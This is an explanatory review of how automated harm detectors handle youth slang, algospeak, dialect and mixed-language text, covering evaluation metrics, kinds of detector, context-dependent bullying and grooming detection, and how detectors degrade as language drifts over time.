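# Detecting harm in changing youth slang and mixed-language text

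## How automated harm detection works

Automated harm detection uses software to judge whether writing is harmful. Social platforms, games, schools and AI chatbots use it to check people's messages for bullying, hate, signs of self-harm, and grooming, in which an adult prepares a child for abuse. A harm detector is any system that makes this judgement, from a list of banned words to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Most detectors learn from examples that human annotators have labelled harmful or harmless, and they work best on writing that resembles those examples.

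A detector can make two kinds of error: false positives, where it flags harmless text, and misses, where it fails to flag harmful text. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) attribute both to systems judging harm by vocabulary and surface form instead of by what a message does. (Two of the three work for a company that builds safety systems.) They imagine a 13-year-old receiving the message "don't tell your mum about our chats" from an unknown adult, which is grooming, and the same message from an older sibling planning a surprise present, which is not.

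Adolescents matter for harm detection because they use words that the adults who label training data may not know, and because some harms particularly affect them. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), for instance, sets out separate rules for harmful body ideals and dangerous challenges. New words spread to and from teenagers through contact between groups. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026), a study of slang on Reddit, found that a term is more likely to spread when the people using it connect different parts of the network. Using a term in many different contexts may help it spread but also make it harder for newcomers to learn. *From sunblock to softblock* (2026) compares new words in 260 million English tweets with those in published writing. In published writing, the strongest driver of new words is the need to name things in subjects of growing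 cultural importance. Both studies cover users at large, so they are only indirect evidence about teenagers, but they suggest how a word can reach a platform whose detector has no labelled example of it.

### Five kinds of language variation

Youth slang is the informal vocabulary of children, adolescents and young adults, often with meanings that outsiders do not know. For example, "Your solo ate" means the solo was superb.

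Algospeak is wording or spelling that writers change so that people still understand it but automated moderation is less likely to act on it. In "I unalived my houseplant", "unalived" replaces "killed". Slang can be just as hard for a detector to interpret, but its users are talking to their friends and may not be thinking about moderation.

A dialect is a community's variety of a language, with its own grammar as well as its own words. African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans use, has a habitual "be", as in "He be practising after school", which means that he regularly practises then. Slang changes quickly but this grammar is stable, so newer data alone will not fix a detector that mistakes the grammar for hostility.

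Code-switching is the use of two or more languages in one conversation or sentence, as in "Mañana tengo practice, so call me later." Studies of written text often call it code-mixing. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (Sheth, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 43% of the world's population is bilingual and another 13% trilingual. It also reports that multilingual models still do worse on mixed text than on text in one language, mainly because their training data contain too little mixed text.

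Romanised text is written in Latin letters instead of the language's usual script. For example, "Kal milte hain" is romanised Hindi for "see you tomorrow" and involves no switching between languages.

One short message can combine slang, African American English (AAE), algospeak, romanised text and code-switching. For example, "bhai she be eating every show, main toh unalived 💀" is a harmless message that means roughly "brother, she is superb in every show, I'm dead". "Bhai" and "main toh" are romanised Hindi, and switching between Hindi and English is code-switching. "Be eating" joins AAE grammar to a slang verb, and "unalived" is algospeak.

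### From text to action

A detector would usually clean the text of that message first. For example, Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen (2025), in *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats*, put everything in lower case, expanded contractions, replaced web addresses with a marker and turned emoji into words. Replacing the emoji in this message would put the word "skull" beside "unalived", which makes the joke look darker.

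Next the software splits the text into tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model processes as numbers. Models split text in different places. *Toxic Ink on Immutable Paper* (2025), a study of moderating messages on the Ethereum blockchain, gave seven models the same 1,000-byte message and got between 333 and 420 tokens. A common word is often a single token, while a respelling or a romanised word may break into fragments that carry little of its meaning.

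The model then turns the tokens into a score, usually between 0 and 1. A classifier computes the score directly. With a general language model, developers can combine an instruction, a policy and the content into one prompt and use the probability that the model assigns to the answer "violation" as the score, as *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes.

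A score does nothing until someone sets a threshold, the value above which it triggers an action. Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, use two thresholds, so that each message x with score s(x) has three possible fates:

- allow, if s(x) is below the lower threshold;
- flag, if s(x) is above the upper threshold;
- send to human review, otherwise.

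They chose the thresholds on 738 ordinary English posts, taking the pair that sent the fewest posts to reviewers while letting through at most 5% of hateful posts and flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. The thresholds were 0.031 and 0.80. If the message about the show scores 0.35, between the two, it goes to a human reviewer, who may not read Hindi.

Those settings hold only for the kind of text they were based on. When Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues compared 3,017 English posts with machine-made Tamil-English versions, the detector took a different action on about 27% of the pairs. The share of posts sent to review rose from 13.8% to 29.7%, and the share of harmless posts flagged rose from 6.9% to 10.4%. For example, the detector allowed "Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group" in English but flagged the mixed-language version. The share of hateful posts it missed fell from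 4.0% to 1.1%, so mixing languages made this detector more likely to flag posts whether or not they were hateful. The size of the effect is specific to one fairly old model and to synthetic text; another model in the same study changed its action on 61% of the pairs.

### Measuring the errors

Precision is the share of flags that are right. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the detector catches. F1, their harmonic mean, is high only when both are high:

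precision = catches / (catches + false positives)

recall = catches / (catches + misses)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a service has 1,000,000 messages, 1% of them harmful, and its detector has a recall of 85%, the detector catches 8,500 harmful messages and misses 1,500. If it also flags 5% of the 990,000 harmless messages, that adds 49,500 false flags, so only about 15% of all flags are correct. If new slang then cuts recall to 60% and nothing else changes, the detector misses 4,000 harmful messages instead of 1,500.

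| | Recall 85% | Recall 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Catches | 8,500 | 6,000 |
| Misses | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| False positives | 49,500 | 49,500 |
| All flags | 58,000 | 55,500 |
| Precision | 14.7% | 10.8% |
| F1 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Misses have risen by 2,500, but the total number of flags has fallen by only 4%, so a team that watches only its flags may not notice. Spot-checking unflagged messages doesn't help much either unless the sample is large. A random 1,000 would contain one or two harmful messages before the change and about four after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

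The precision is low because harmful messages are rare. If 30% of the messages were harmful, 88% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Test sets often contain a much larger share of harmful messages than real traffic does, which makes precision look higher than it would be in practice. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows this with posts from the social network Bluesky. Annotators judged 2.7% of 1,000 random posts unsafe, and on these 1,000 posts the open model Gemma 4, using Bluesky's rules, had a precision of 0.42. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, 84% of which were unsafe, the model's precision was 0.87.

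Bluesky's own moderation system had perfect precision on the random posts and a recall of 0.12. Its F1 was 0.22. An audit of its flags alone would have found no fault. (The recall figure rests on fewer than thirty harmful posts, so it is rough.)

Unlike all these measures, AUC does not depend on where the threshold is set. It is the probability that a detector scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one, and 0.5 is chance. A detector that ranks texts well can still make many errors if its threshold is badly placed. Both the ranking and the threshold failed when Sabadin and colleagues tested a multilingual toxicity classifier on hateful statements without slurs and on harmless texts that resemble hate, such as replies quoting an insult to condemn it. Its AUC was between 0.52 and 0.64 in eleven languages. Its typical score for harmless texts was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese,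 so a single threshold of 0.5 produced more misses in French and more false positives in Portuguese.

Every one of these figures also takes the human labels as the truth. Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each call 10% of texts harmful and give the same label to 94%. They would agree on 82% if they labelled at random at those rates, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. The Bluesky annotators reached 0.813, which is high. However, when two of the researchers judged which of two AI models had decided better on the posts where the models disagreed, their kappa was only 0.27. Agreement also does not prove that the labels are accurate, because annotators can share a bias.

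### Four kinds of detector

Detectors differ in where their knowledge of language comes from, and this largely determines what a team can do when the language changes.

| Detector | Source of its language knowledge | How a team changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | The people who compile the list | Add or delete entries |
| Fine-tuned classifier | General text, then labelled examples | Add or relabel examples and retrain |
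| Guard model | A large language model's training text, then labelled prompts and responses | Retrain, switch between strict and loose modes, or, in some newer models, supply a policy |
| General language model with a written policy | Its very broad training text, plus the definitions in the policy | Edit the policy |

The word list takes the least computing power and is the easiest to inspect. A moderator can add a new insult in seconds. But the list can't take context into account, and it misses altered spellings such as "h*te" (Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen). In the tests by Sabadin and colleagues, a published lexicon of offensive words flagged 52.7% of the harmless English look-alikes and missed 60.7% of the hateful statements without slurs. These are deliberately hard cases, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday traffic. In the Hindi test, the lexicon had no false positives and a 100%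 miss rate because the test was in Latin letters and the lexicon's Hindi entries were not. Restoring the very common words that the researchers had filtered out mostly exchanged one error for the other, cutting English misses to 45.7% but raising false positives to 70.2%.

A fine-tuned classifier is a language model, usually small, that developers train further on labelled examples for a single task. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier never receives the written policy. Annotators use the policy to label thousands of texts, and the classifier learns to identify harm from what the texts labelled harmful have in common. A new rule therefore requires new labels and more training, as does a new word whose meaning the classifier cannot work out from context.

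Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) show in *To Jev or Not?* how closely a classifier is tied to its training data. They trained DistilBERT, a small, widely used model, on one hate-speech dataset at a time. On new texts from the same dataset, it scored 0.80 to 0.82 in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts. The version trained on comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter fell to 0.273 on HateCheck, a set of short cases that test specific abilities. The datasets also differ in their definitions, sources and annotators, so vocabulary explains only an unknown part of that drop.

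Much of the research shares this dependence. Perspective, a toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit, was for years a common choice for measuring harm. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) sorted 223 papers by their use of it: 83 used it as a baseline, 61 to score the behaviour of language models, 50 to measure online discourse and 29 to filter training data. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service ends on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users migrate to a replacement.

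Guard models are language models that developers train to judge whether messages to or from an AI system are safe. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the team built one. They trained Qwen3, a general model, on 1.19 million labelled samples. Language models wrote many of the prompts, some around keywords that the team had chosen for each type of harm. Other Qwen models voted on the labels, and a translation model translated the data into 15 more languages, though Chinese and English still make up almost half of it. A model trained this way can cover many languages and types of harm, but it can learn slang only from the general model's original training text or from samples whose writers, human or AI, thought to include it.

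Qwen3Guard also has a middle label, "controversial", which an operator can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). For the largest version, switching from strict to loose raises F1 from 68.9 to 82.8 on one set of chatbot prompts and lowers it from 91.4 to 76.0 on another. The two sets use different thresholds for harm, so neither setting is best for both.

In the eleven-language tests, guard models separated hate from its look-alikes better than the toxicity classifier did in most languages, although they were not designed for that task. The largest Qwen3Guard missed 8.6% of slur-free hate in English and 77.1% in romanised Hindi. Some guard models are also hard to adapt to a new policy. On random Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.14 for Llama Guard 4 with its built-in categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. The general model they paired it with reached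 0.44. Newer guard models are designed to adapt more easily. In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) present a compact model that accepts a custom policy, but they warn that it may under-detect harm in dialects and languages that are poorly represented in its data.

The remaining option is to give a general model written rules. OpenAI publishes its teen policies as prompts that developers can edit without retraining a model, and they could add a definition of a new slang term the same way. It is less certain how well a model follows such an edit. In the Bluesky study, adding detailed rules and exceptions to bare label definitions roughly halved the share of posts flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%. Gemini 3.5 had the highest F1, at 0.60. Paschalides and colleagues, working mostly with smaller models, found that giving a model the dataset's definition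 of hate changed between 2.8% and 28% of its predictions. Across 28 comparisons, agreement with the labels significantly improved in eight and worsened in eight.

The two results are compatible. Bluesky's annotators applied the same categories that the models were given, whereas the labels in older datasets may never have closely matched their stated definitions. Even so, adding a rule to a policy may not change how a model behaves. When Majumdar and colleagues asked Gemma 4 to cite the rules behind its decisions on moderated posts, it never cited half of the 177 available, although some of those rules may not have applied to any of the posts. A team that edits its policy still needs labelled examples to find out how the edit affected the model's decisions.

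Simpler detectors remain in use because they are faster and cheaper. The lightest classifiers in the game-chat study took under 10 milliseconds per message on an ordinary processor. On HateCheck, GPT-6 Sol took about 1.4 seconds per text and cost $1.18 per thousand texts, or nearly $1,200 for the million messages in the example above. Jev, a hosted model that only picks from a fixed set of answers, came within 1.6 points of GPT-6 Sol's macro-F1 for about $33 per million. OpenAI combines the two types: in areas such as self-harm, small, fast classifiers with high recall select content for a slower reasoning model to review. If the first classifier misses a harmful message because the slang is unfamiliar, the message never reaches the model most likely to interpret it correctly.

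## Youth slang whose harm depends on context

"Let him cook" means roughly "leave him to it, he knows what he's doing". Gamers use it both to praise and to mock, and Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) give a real exchange of each kind in *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*. In the first, one player recommends a stream by TimeCrafter, and another replies that TimeCrafter is insane at building. The first player agrees with "Fr fr let him cook" ("fr" means "for real"), and the second predicts that TimeCrafter will win the whole tournament. In the other exchange, a player scoffs at a rival for thinking he can take him on one-on-one, and a second player answers, "Let him cook lmaoo". The first player promises that the rival will lose and gets three skull emoji in reply, which here stand for laughter.

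The earlier turns separate the two readings most clearly, because the phrase follows admiration in one exchange and scorn in the other. The skulls confirm the mockery, but they appear two messages later. The "lmaoo" in the message itself hints at mockery, but friends also laugh when they compliment each other. The platform doesn't distinguish the two readings, because both exchanges come from gaming.

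A detector that receives only the words "let him cook" must score both exchanges the same, so it flags both or allows both. Allowing both may well be right here, because mocking an absent rival before a match is ordinary banter. If classmates aimed the same phrase at one unpopular pupil every day, it would be bullying, and the detector could not distinguish that from the other two uses.

"You ate that up" is normally a compliment, but on social media it can also mock. A user posts pictures of her progress in art, a friend writes "OMGG you ate that up fr", and the artist thanks her. Another user posts a selfie and gets "You ate that up ig" with a skull emoji, where "ig" ("I guess") takes the compliment back. Someone else adds "Sis really thought…", and the user deletes the selfie. The best evidence of harm, the second reply and the deletion, comes after the first reply, so a detector that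 scores each message once, when it is sent, cannot use that evidence.

The platform matters more for words whose usual meaning differs between communities. "L" originally meant a lost game and is now used to attack someone's status.

The meaning also depends on how well the speakers know each other, which none of these exchanges shows. For *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 66 Chinese people aged 13 to 21 and gathered 5,092 messages that the young people considered toxic and adults did not. The participants were less likely to call a message toxic if it came from a friend, partner or acquaintance than if it came from a stranger. But when they found a message from someone close to them toxic, they rated it as riskier, especially if it came from family. A detector therefore can't just discount messages from friends and relatives.

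Li and colleagues also gave five language models details such as the reader's age and gender and the sender's relationship to the reader. Accuracy rose in all five, by 0.9 to 11.8 percentage points. Qwen2.5 improved the most, from 54.0% to 65.8%, which is still poor for a yes-or-no question. It is hard to credit the relationship itself for these gains, because the harmless messages all came from public datasets and the researchers recorded every one as coming from a stranger. Even the best-performing model, GPT-4o, often missed short, sarcastic messages such as "Actually, everyone knows whether you've worked hard or not".

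### Who recognises the risk

Mehta and Giunchiglia measured how well different groups understand the slang of Generation Alpha, people born between 2010 and 2024. Mehta, who led the work, belongs to that generation and was in middle school at the time. The two researchers collected 100 expressions: 42 from gaming, 34 from social media and 24 from video platforms. They tested 24 young people aged 11 to 14, 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and four language models on what each expression means, how its meaning changes with context and what safety risks it can carry.

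| Group | Safety risks | Context | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young people | 92.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Moderators | 38.0% | 45.0% | 72.0% |
| Parents | 35.0% | 42.0% | 68.0% |
| Claude | 42.3% | 56.2% | 68.1% |
| GPT-4 | 38.4% | 52.3% | 64.2% |
| Gemini | 36.2% | 48.7% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3 | 32.5% | 42.1% | 58.3% |

Adults and models could usually explain an expression but usually missed how it could hurt someone. The models did best on open insults such as "NPC behavior", which likens a person to a background character in a game. Claude recognised 75.8% of these direct risks, 48.9% of masked risks such as "is it acoustic", which plays on "autistic", and 41.5% of expressions that had become harmful over time. The other three models scored lower in each category but followed the same order.

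The 92% figure shows that young people largely agree with each other about what the slang means. The researchers marked the models against interpretations that young people had validated, and judged the young participants' own answers by how well they matched their generation's usage. If young people shared a blind spot, for instance about an adult who flatters them, the test would not detect it. The low scores of parents and moderators are more informative because they show how far adults' understanding is from young people's, whether or not young people's understanding is complete.

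The groups also did different tasks. The young people worked from platform screenshots and hypothetical interactions. Parents interpreted the expressions in an online questionnaire, and moderators judged borderline cases like those they see at work. The different materials may therefore explain part of the gap of more than 50 points between young people and adults.

The models received the least information, only a prompt with a single expression and a request for "any potential safety concerns or harmful interpretations". This tests whether a model can identify mockery as a possible meaning of "let him cook". That ability is useful in a detector, but a model that has it may still misjudge a particular message. The models also had no harmless messages to judge, so the scores don't measure false positives.

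The samples are also small. If each score is a share of 100 expressions, its margin of error is about ten points either way, too wide to rank the four models with confidence. The paper reports that 76% of the 24 young users were reluctant to discuss worrying interactions with their parents, but no whole number of people out of 24 gives that percentage.

In *The Evolution of Gen Alpha Slang*, Ishita and Mamidi (2025) tested how well four systems understood slang by having them translate more than 100 terms from English into Hindi, both alone and in sentences. The terms came from slang dictionaries, forums and social media. Errors included translating "GOAT", short for "greatest of all time", as the animal and "bet", which means "agreed", as a gamble. About 89% of the errors involved a meaning that depends on culture, and the systems mistranslated 73% of the gaming terms.

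In Mehta and Giunchiglia's study, by contrast, gaming terms were the best understood. Both results can be right, because translating a term is harder than understanding it. A system may interpret "noob" correctly and still have no natural Hindi word for it. The systems in the translation study, which included ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.0, are also about as old as those in Mehta and Giunchiglia's.

The corpus is loosely assembled. It includes "noob" and "B4", which predate Generation Alpha, and the paper gives the average term length as 2.9 characters in one place and 1.9 in another. Its list of mental health words that have become slang is more useful. Teenagers write "triggered" when they are annoyed and "trauma" for a minor upset, so a self-harm detector that gives those words their clinical meaning would produce false positives.

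### What context adds

Newer models define more slang correctly, and they do much better when given an example sentence. In *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, Denitto and Savoldi (2026) asked four models to define slang from LGBTQ communities, including terms such as "slay" and "tea" that are also youth slang. For two of the models, they checked 50 definitions by hand in each of two conditions: the term alone, and the term with an example sentence and a prompt identifying it as queer slang. With the added context, the share of correct definitions rose from 70% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, and from 64% to 90% for Llama 4 Scout, whose remaining definitions were partly correct.

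The sentence and the hint changed together in that comparison, so the gain is not due to context alone. A separate check suggested that Claude may have been trained on many of the example sentences. More importantly, Denitto and Savoldi had removed harmful and vulgar sentences from their dataset, so a perfect score shows that a model can explain slang in harmless use, but not that it can tell a compliment from mockery.

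The dataset also shows that a matching word is weak evidence of what a term means in a sentence. A search of Urban Dictionary entries for the dataset's terms returned 3,184 sentences. In 1,833 of them (58%), the term had an unrelated meaning, such as "bear" referring to the animal.

*Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on real teenage conversations. Twenty-six adolescents aged 12 to 18, some of them at risk of suicide, donated 80,053 Instagram direct messages. The test set was 7,525 messages the donors had received. Human annotators, who could read the ten messages before each one, labelled 40 of them as harassment.

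The researchers gave Llama 4 Scout each message together with the 50 before it. Whenever the model labeled a message "harassment", they ran it again with stricter instructions, which cut false positives from 156 to 109. They compared this method with Toxic-BERT, a common toxicity classifier that scored each message alone, and with a vote among 30 classifiers they had trained on public social media data.

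| Detector | Catches | Misses | False positives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout with 50 earlier messages | 24 | 16 | 109 | 18% | 60% |
| Toxic-BERT on single messages | 13 | 27 | 135 | 9% | 33% |
| Vote of 30 classifiers | 16 | 24 | 82 | 16% | 40% |

Context probably contributed to this result, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Llama 4 Scout is far larger than Toxic-BERT, and the comparison doesn't include its results without the earlier messages. Lu and colleagues also refined their prompts on the same labelled messages they used for the reported results, so the model would probably perform worse on new conversations. Even with that advantage, more than four in five of its flags were wrong, and it missed indirect hostility, such as a message whose sender had loathed someone for years.

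People also found the task hard. Two annotators labelled each message with ten earlier messages as context. They agreed on 97.2% of messages, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.112, because harassment was so rare that random labelling at the same rates would have produced about 96.8% agreement. A third annotator settled the disagreements. The 40 positive labels therefore rest on judgements about which annotators often differed.

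### Judging what a message does

Sabadin and colleagues argue that context matters so much because harm lies in what a message does. The most serious online harms are acts, such as persuading a child to keep a secret, cutting someone off from the people who support them or threatening them into compliance. People commit these acts in every language, but the words they use differ between communities and change over time. A detector that learns to recognise the acts would therefore have a more stable target than one that learns the words.

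In their example, a stranger who sends "don't tell your mum about our chats" separates the child from the person most likely to intervene, while a sibling who sends it is only protecting a surprise. A reader can distinguish the two only by the sender, the recipient and the rest of the conversation.

Research on grooming supports the claim that harmful acts often use harmless words. Sabadin and colleagues draw on a 2016 analysis by Lorenzo-Dus, Izura and Pérez-Tattam of 24 chat logs between convicted groomers and adults posing as children. The groomers built trust through praise, small talk and questions about the child's activities and relationships. They isolated the child, partly by asking for secrecy, tested whether the child would comply, and introduced sexual topics. Most of these strategies contain nothing that a word list would match. They also overlapped and did not follow a fixed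 order, so detection cannot depend on the early stages ending before later ones begin.

Bihani, Ringenberg and Rayz (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory*, turned this kind of analysis into a score. They used human annotations of twelve strategies in chats with sexual predators, including secrecy, personal compliments, negative comments about the child's family and requests for images. Each strategy s counts as 0 if it is absent from a passage c, 0.5 if it is partly present and 1 if it is fully present. The risk is the sum:

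risk(c) = s₁(c) + s₂(c) + … + s₁₂(c)

They then trained Sentence-BERT, a small model that represents the meaning of sentences as numbers, to predict the sum from three consecutive messages. In chats with real victims, its typical error was about 1.1 strategies on passages of moderate risk and 3.0 on severe ones (the square roots of the mean squared errors, 1.28 and 9.10). The researchers found that many of the severe passages contained no explicitly sexual or predatory language. The model appeared to rely on surface wording even though it had been trained to predict the acts themselves.

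Bullying also depends on what people do over a whole conversation. Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?*, define it by intent, repetition and an imbalance of power, none of which one message can establish. For example, "let him cook" is a joke when one player says it but part of a campaign when five classmates say it in a row. The survey *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* (2026) notes that models that accept long inputs can now analyse comments together with conversation histories and records of how users interact.

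Some of the evidence may instead be explained by a lack of training examples. On HateCheck, the set of short test cases, four models from 2021 correctly allowed only about 18% to 40% of harmless sentences in which people reclaim a slur, but they handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues attribute the difference to training data, which contain plenty of friendly swearing but little friendly use of slurs. That supports their view that the models were judging words. It also suggests that an ordinary classifier can learn to distinguish two uses of a word if it gets enough examples of both, without anyone redefining harm.

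Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge that their main claim is untested. They predict that a detector built around function would rank harmful messages above harmless look-alikes about as well as a native speaker does, and perform more consistently across languages. When they tested five existing detectors in eleven languages, nearly every pairing of detector and language fell short of native speakers, but the result shows only that existing systems fail. They know of no public dataset, in any language, that pairs grooming messages with harmless ones in the same words. They also declare a commercial interest, since the company they work for or advise develops detectors of this kind.

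### Objections to judging function

A detector still has to interpret the language of a message to identify its function. Mehta and Giunchiglia list "keep it lowkey" as a phrase that can be used to ask a child for secrecy, and a model that can't interpret "lowkey" will miss the request. If the child agrees by answering "bet", a system that interprets this as a remark about gambling will miss the agreement too. Sabadin and colleagues argue that judging function changes what a model needs to learn from training data, but concede that communities whose language has little data would still need more of it.

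In *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification*, Bihani and Rayz (2025) trained three small models to sort four-message passages into three levels of grooming risk. They attribute many of the errors to misspellings, abbreviations, emoji and other unfamiliar tokens. Their figures support this only in part. Chats with decoys, adults who pose as children, had the most unfamiliar tokens (30.8%) and the worst results. But the models did slightly better on chats with police officers than on chats with real victims, even though the police chats had more unfamiliar tokens (26.7% against 20.7%).

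Much of what researchers know about grooming comes from conversations with decoys, not children, and almost all of those conversations are in English. A decoy may answer differently from a frightened or flattered 13-year-old, and the groomer's next message depends on the answer. Bihani and Rayz found that the models' F1 on the middle level of risk was 0.26 to 0.27 in decoy chats, 0.39 to 0.43 in chats with real victims and 0.46 to 0.49 in chats with police. They trained a separate model for each kind of chat, so these figures show that the conversations differ but do not measure how well a detector trained on decoy chats would work for a real child. Every chat also involved a predator, so the results do not show how often such a detector would flag harmless messages like the sibling's about the surprise present.

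Bullying research has a similar gap because ethical and legal limits keep researchers from accessing most real conversations between minors. Kazemi and colleagues compared AI-written conversations with "authentic" ones, in which teenagers played assigned roles, such as bully, victim or supporter, in invented scenarios. The AI-written conversations kept the broad pattern of bullies dominating victims, but GPT-4o toned down the harmful content, Grok-2 exaggerated the aggression and Llama 3.3 blurred the differences between roles. A detector trained on AI-written conversations could learn inaccurate patterns of how bullying develops.

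The last objection is about privacy. To judge a single message, Lu and colleagues' system processed up to 50 others, nearly all of them harmless. The people who donated their conversations had agreed to this, and software removed names and places before the researchers gained access. But the conversations also included messages from the people who wrote to the donors, and a service that ran such a system on everyone would analyse many ordinary private conversations between teenagers. Sabadin and colleagues also acknowledge this drawback.

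A service could reduce the exposure by analysing only conversations in which a lightweight single-message classifier had flagged something. But a classifier that detects harmful words would probably miss a request to keep chats from a parent.

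## How detectors fall behind as words change

A detector learns from examples written in a particular period, but the language it receives keeps changing. Drift is a change over time in that language or in what it means. If x is a text and y is its correct label, harmful or harmless, the mixture of texts and labels that a detector faces is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) is how common each text is, and P(y | x) is the probability that a text with that wording is harmful. Either one can change while the other stays the same.

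P(x) changes when new words appear. A detector trained before "rizz" (charm) became popular has no labelled examples of the word, although a compliment that uses it is as harmless as any other. P(x) also changes when familiar kinds of text become more or less common. If a forum bans its most abusive members, hateful posts become rarer even though no word has changed meaning.

P(y | x), the probability of a label given the text, changes when the same words come to mean something else. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult. The correct label can also change when a community reclaims a slur or when people start to find a familiar expression offensive.

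How a team should repair its detector depends on which of these has changed. If only P(x) has changed, the old labels are still right and the detector needs more examples. If P(y | x) has changed, some of the old labels are now wrong. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 training posts containing "snowflake" were insults, and 400 of every 1,000 are today. A detector that relied on this word alone would estimate the risk at 5% when it is now 40%, and the old examples would reinforce the mistake. The rest of the sentence usually helps, but a short reply such as "ok snowflake" provides little other context.

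### Everyday words that became insults

Some changes of meaning take decades. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) lists 19 everyday English words that gained a derogatory sense and kept their old one, including "snowflake", "ratchet", "curry" and "swine". A word list can't distinguish the two senses, so it either flags "snowflake" in weather reports or misses it as an insult.

The researchers started with 21,263 entries from nine lists of abusive vocabulary. They kept words that had both a neutral and an offensive definition in Wiktionary and occurred both in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 to 2024. They then used a small language model to check the definitions with the word hidden, which cut the list to 522. Finally, they had two Gemini 3 models judge each word in two roles, as a linguist of the early 20th century and as a modern one. Words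 judged offensive in only one role became candidates.

This last step gave inconsistent results. On average, two runs of the same model shared only about 20% of their candidates, and runs of different models shared about 5%. The researchers therefore pooled ten runs of each model, kept the 23 words that both models had found, and removed four by hand, including "simp" and "stan", which are common in youth slang.

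The list is more useful as a set of clear examples than as a measure of how often meanings change. All 19 words moved from neutral to derogatory, but Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources, because old newspapers rarely printed insults. Reclaimed slurs, which move in the other direction, had little chance of appearing. The sources also leave a gap between 1964 and 2001, so they can't be used to date a change within those years. The instructions for the historical role gave "snowflake" as an example of an inoffensive word, so its appearance on the final list is not an independent discovery. The researchers did not test any detector on the words.

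In a 2020 study by Florio and others, cited by Franzese and colleagues, hate-speech models lost more than 10 to 15% of their macro-F1 on text from a period distant from their training data. Later studies found similar losses in several languages. Most of these studies used small classifiers based on BERT, or older methods, trained on one dated set of hate-speech labels. Large language models are trained on far more text from far more years, so it was unclear whether their performance would decline in the same way.

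### Twenty models on six years of posts

Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, and also included two commercial scoring services, Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation API. The test used 3,000 English Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The labels came from a dataset that Haber, Vidgen and colleagues collected in Singapore for *Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data* (2023). The language models were told to classify each post as "respectful" or "toxic" and were given no examples.

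GPT-4o had the best average score over the six years, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 for 2017 to 0.60 for 2022. Most of the other models also got worse on hateful posts but better on harmless ones. For example, the F1 of mT0-large, an open multilingual model, fell from 0.50 to 0.38 on hateful posts and rose from 0.55 to 0.63 on harmless ones.

Changes in language after training can't explain this apparent ageing, because GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023 and every post in the test is older than that. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest instead that models rely too much on older associations, for which the training data contain more evidence. A model would then keep interpreting "gammon" as ham even though its training data also included the word's use as an insult.

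A simpler explanation is that the later posts contained less hate. Rarer harm lowers precision, and with it F1 on hateful posts, even if a detector treats each kind of post exactly as before. The paper does not report the share of hateful posts in each year, but its scores make it possible to estimate that share. One of the small models, FLAN-T5-small, never caught a hateful post in any year, which suggests that it called everything harmless. For such a model, recall on harmless posts is 1 and precision equals n, the share of posts that are harmless. Therefore

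F1 on harmless posts = 2n / (1 + n), so n = F1 / (2 − F1)

Its F1 on harmless posts was 0.671 for 2017 and 0.828 for 2022, which gives n = 0.50 and n = 0.71, so the hateful share fell from about 50% to about 29%. Given these shares, GPT-4o's two F1 scores for 2017 imply that it caught about 81% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged about 31% of harmless ones. The last column of this table shows what its F1 would have been if those two rates had stayed at their 2017 levels.

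| Year | Estimated share of hateful posts | GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts | F1 expected from the changing share alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 50% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2018 | 38% | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 2019 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2020 | 32% | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 2021 | 30% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 2022 | 29% | 0.60 | 0.63 |

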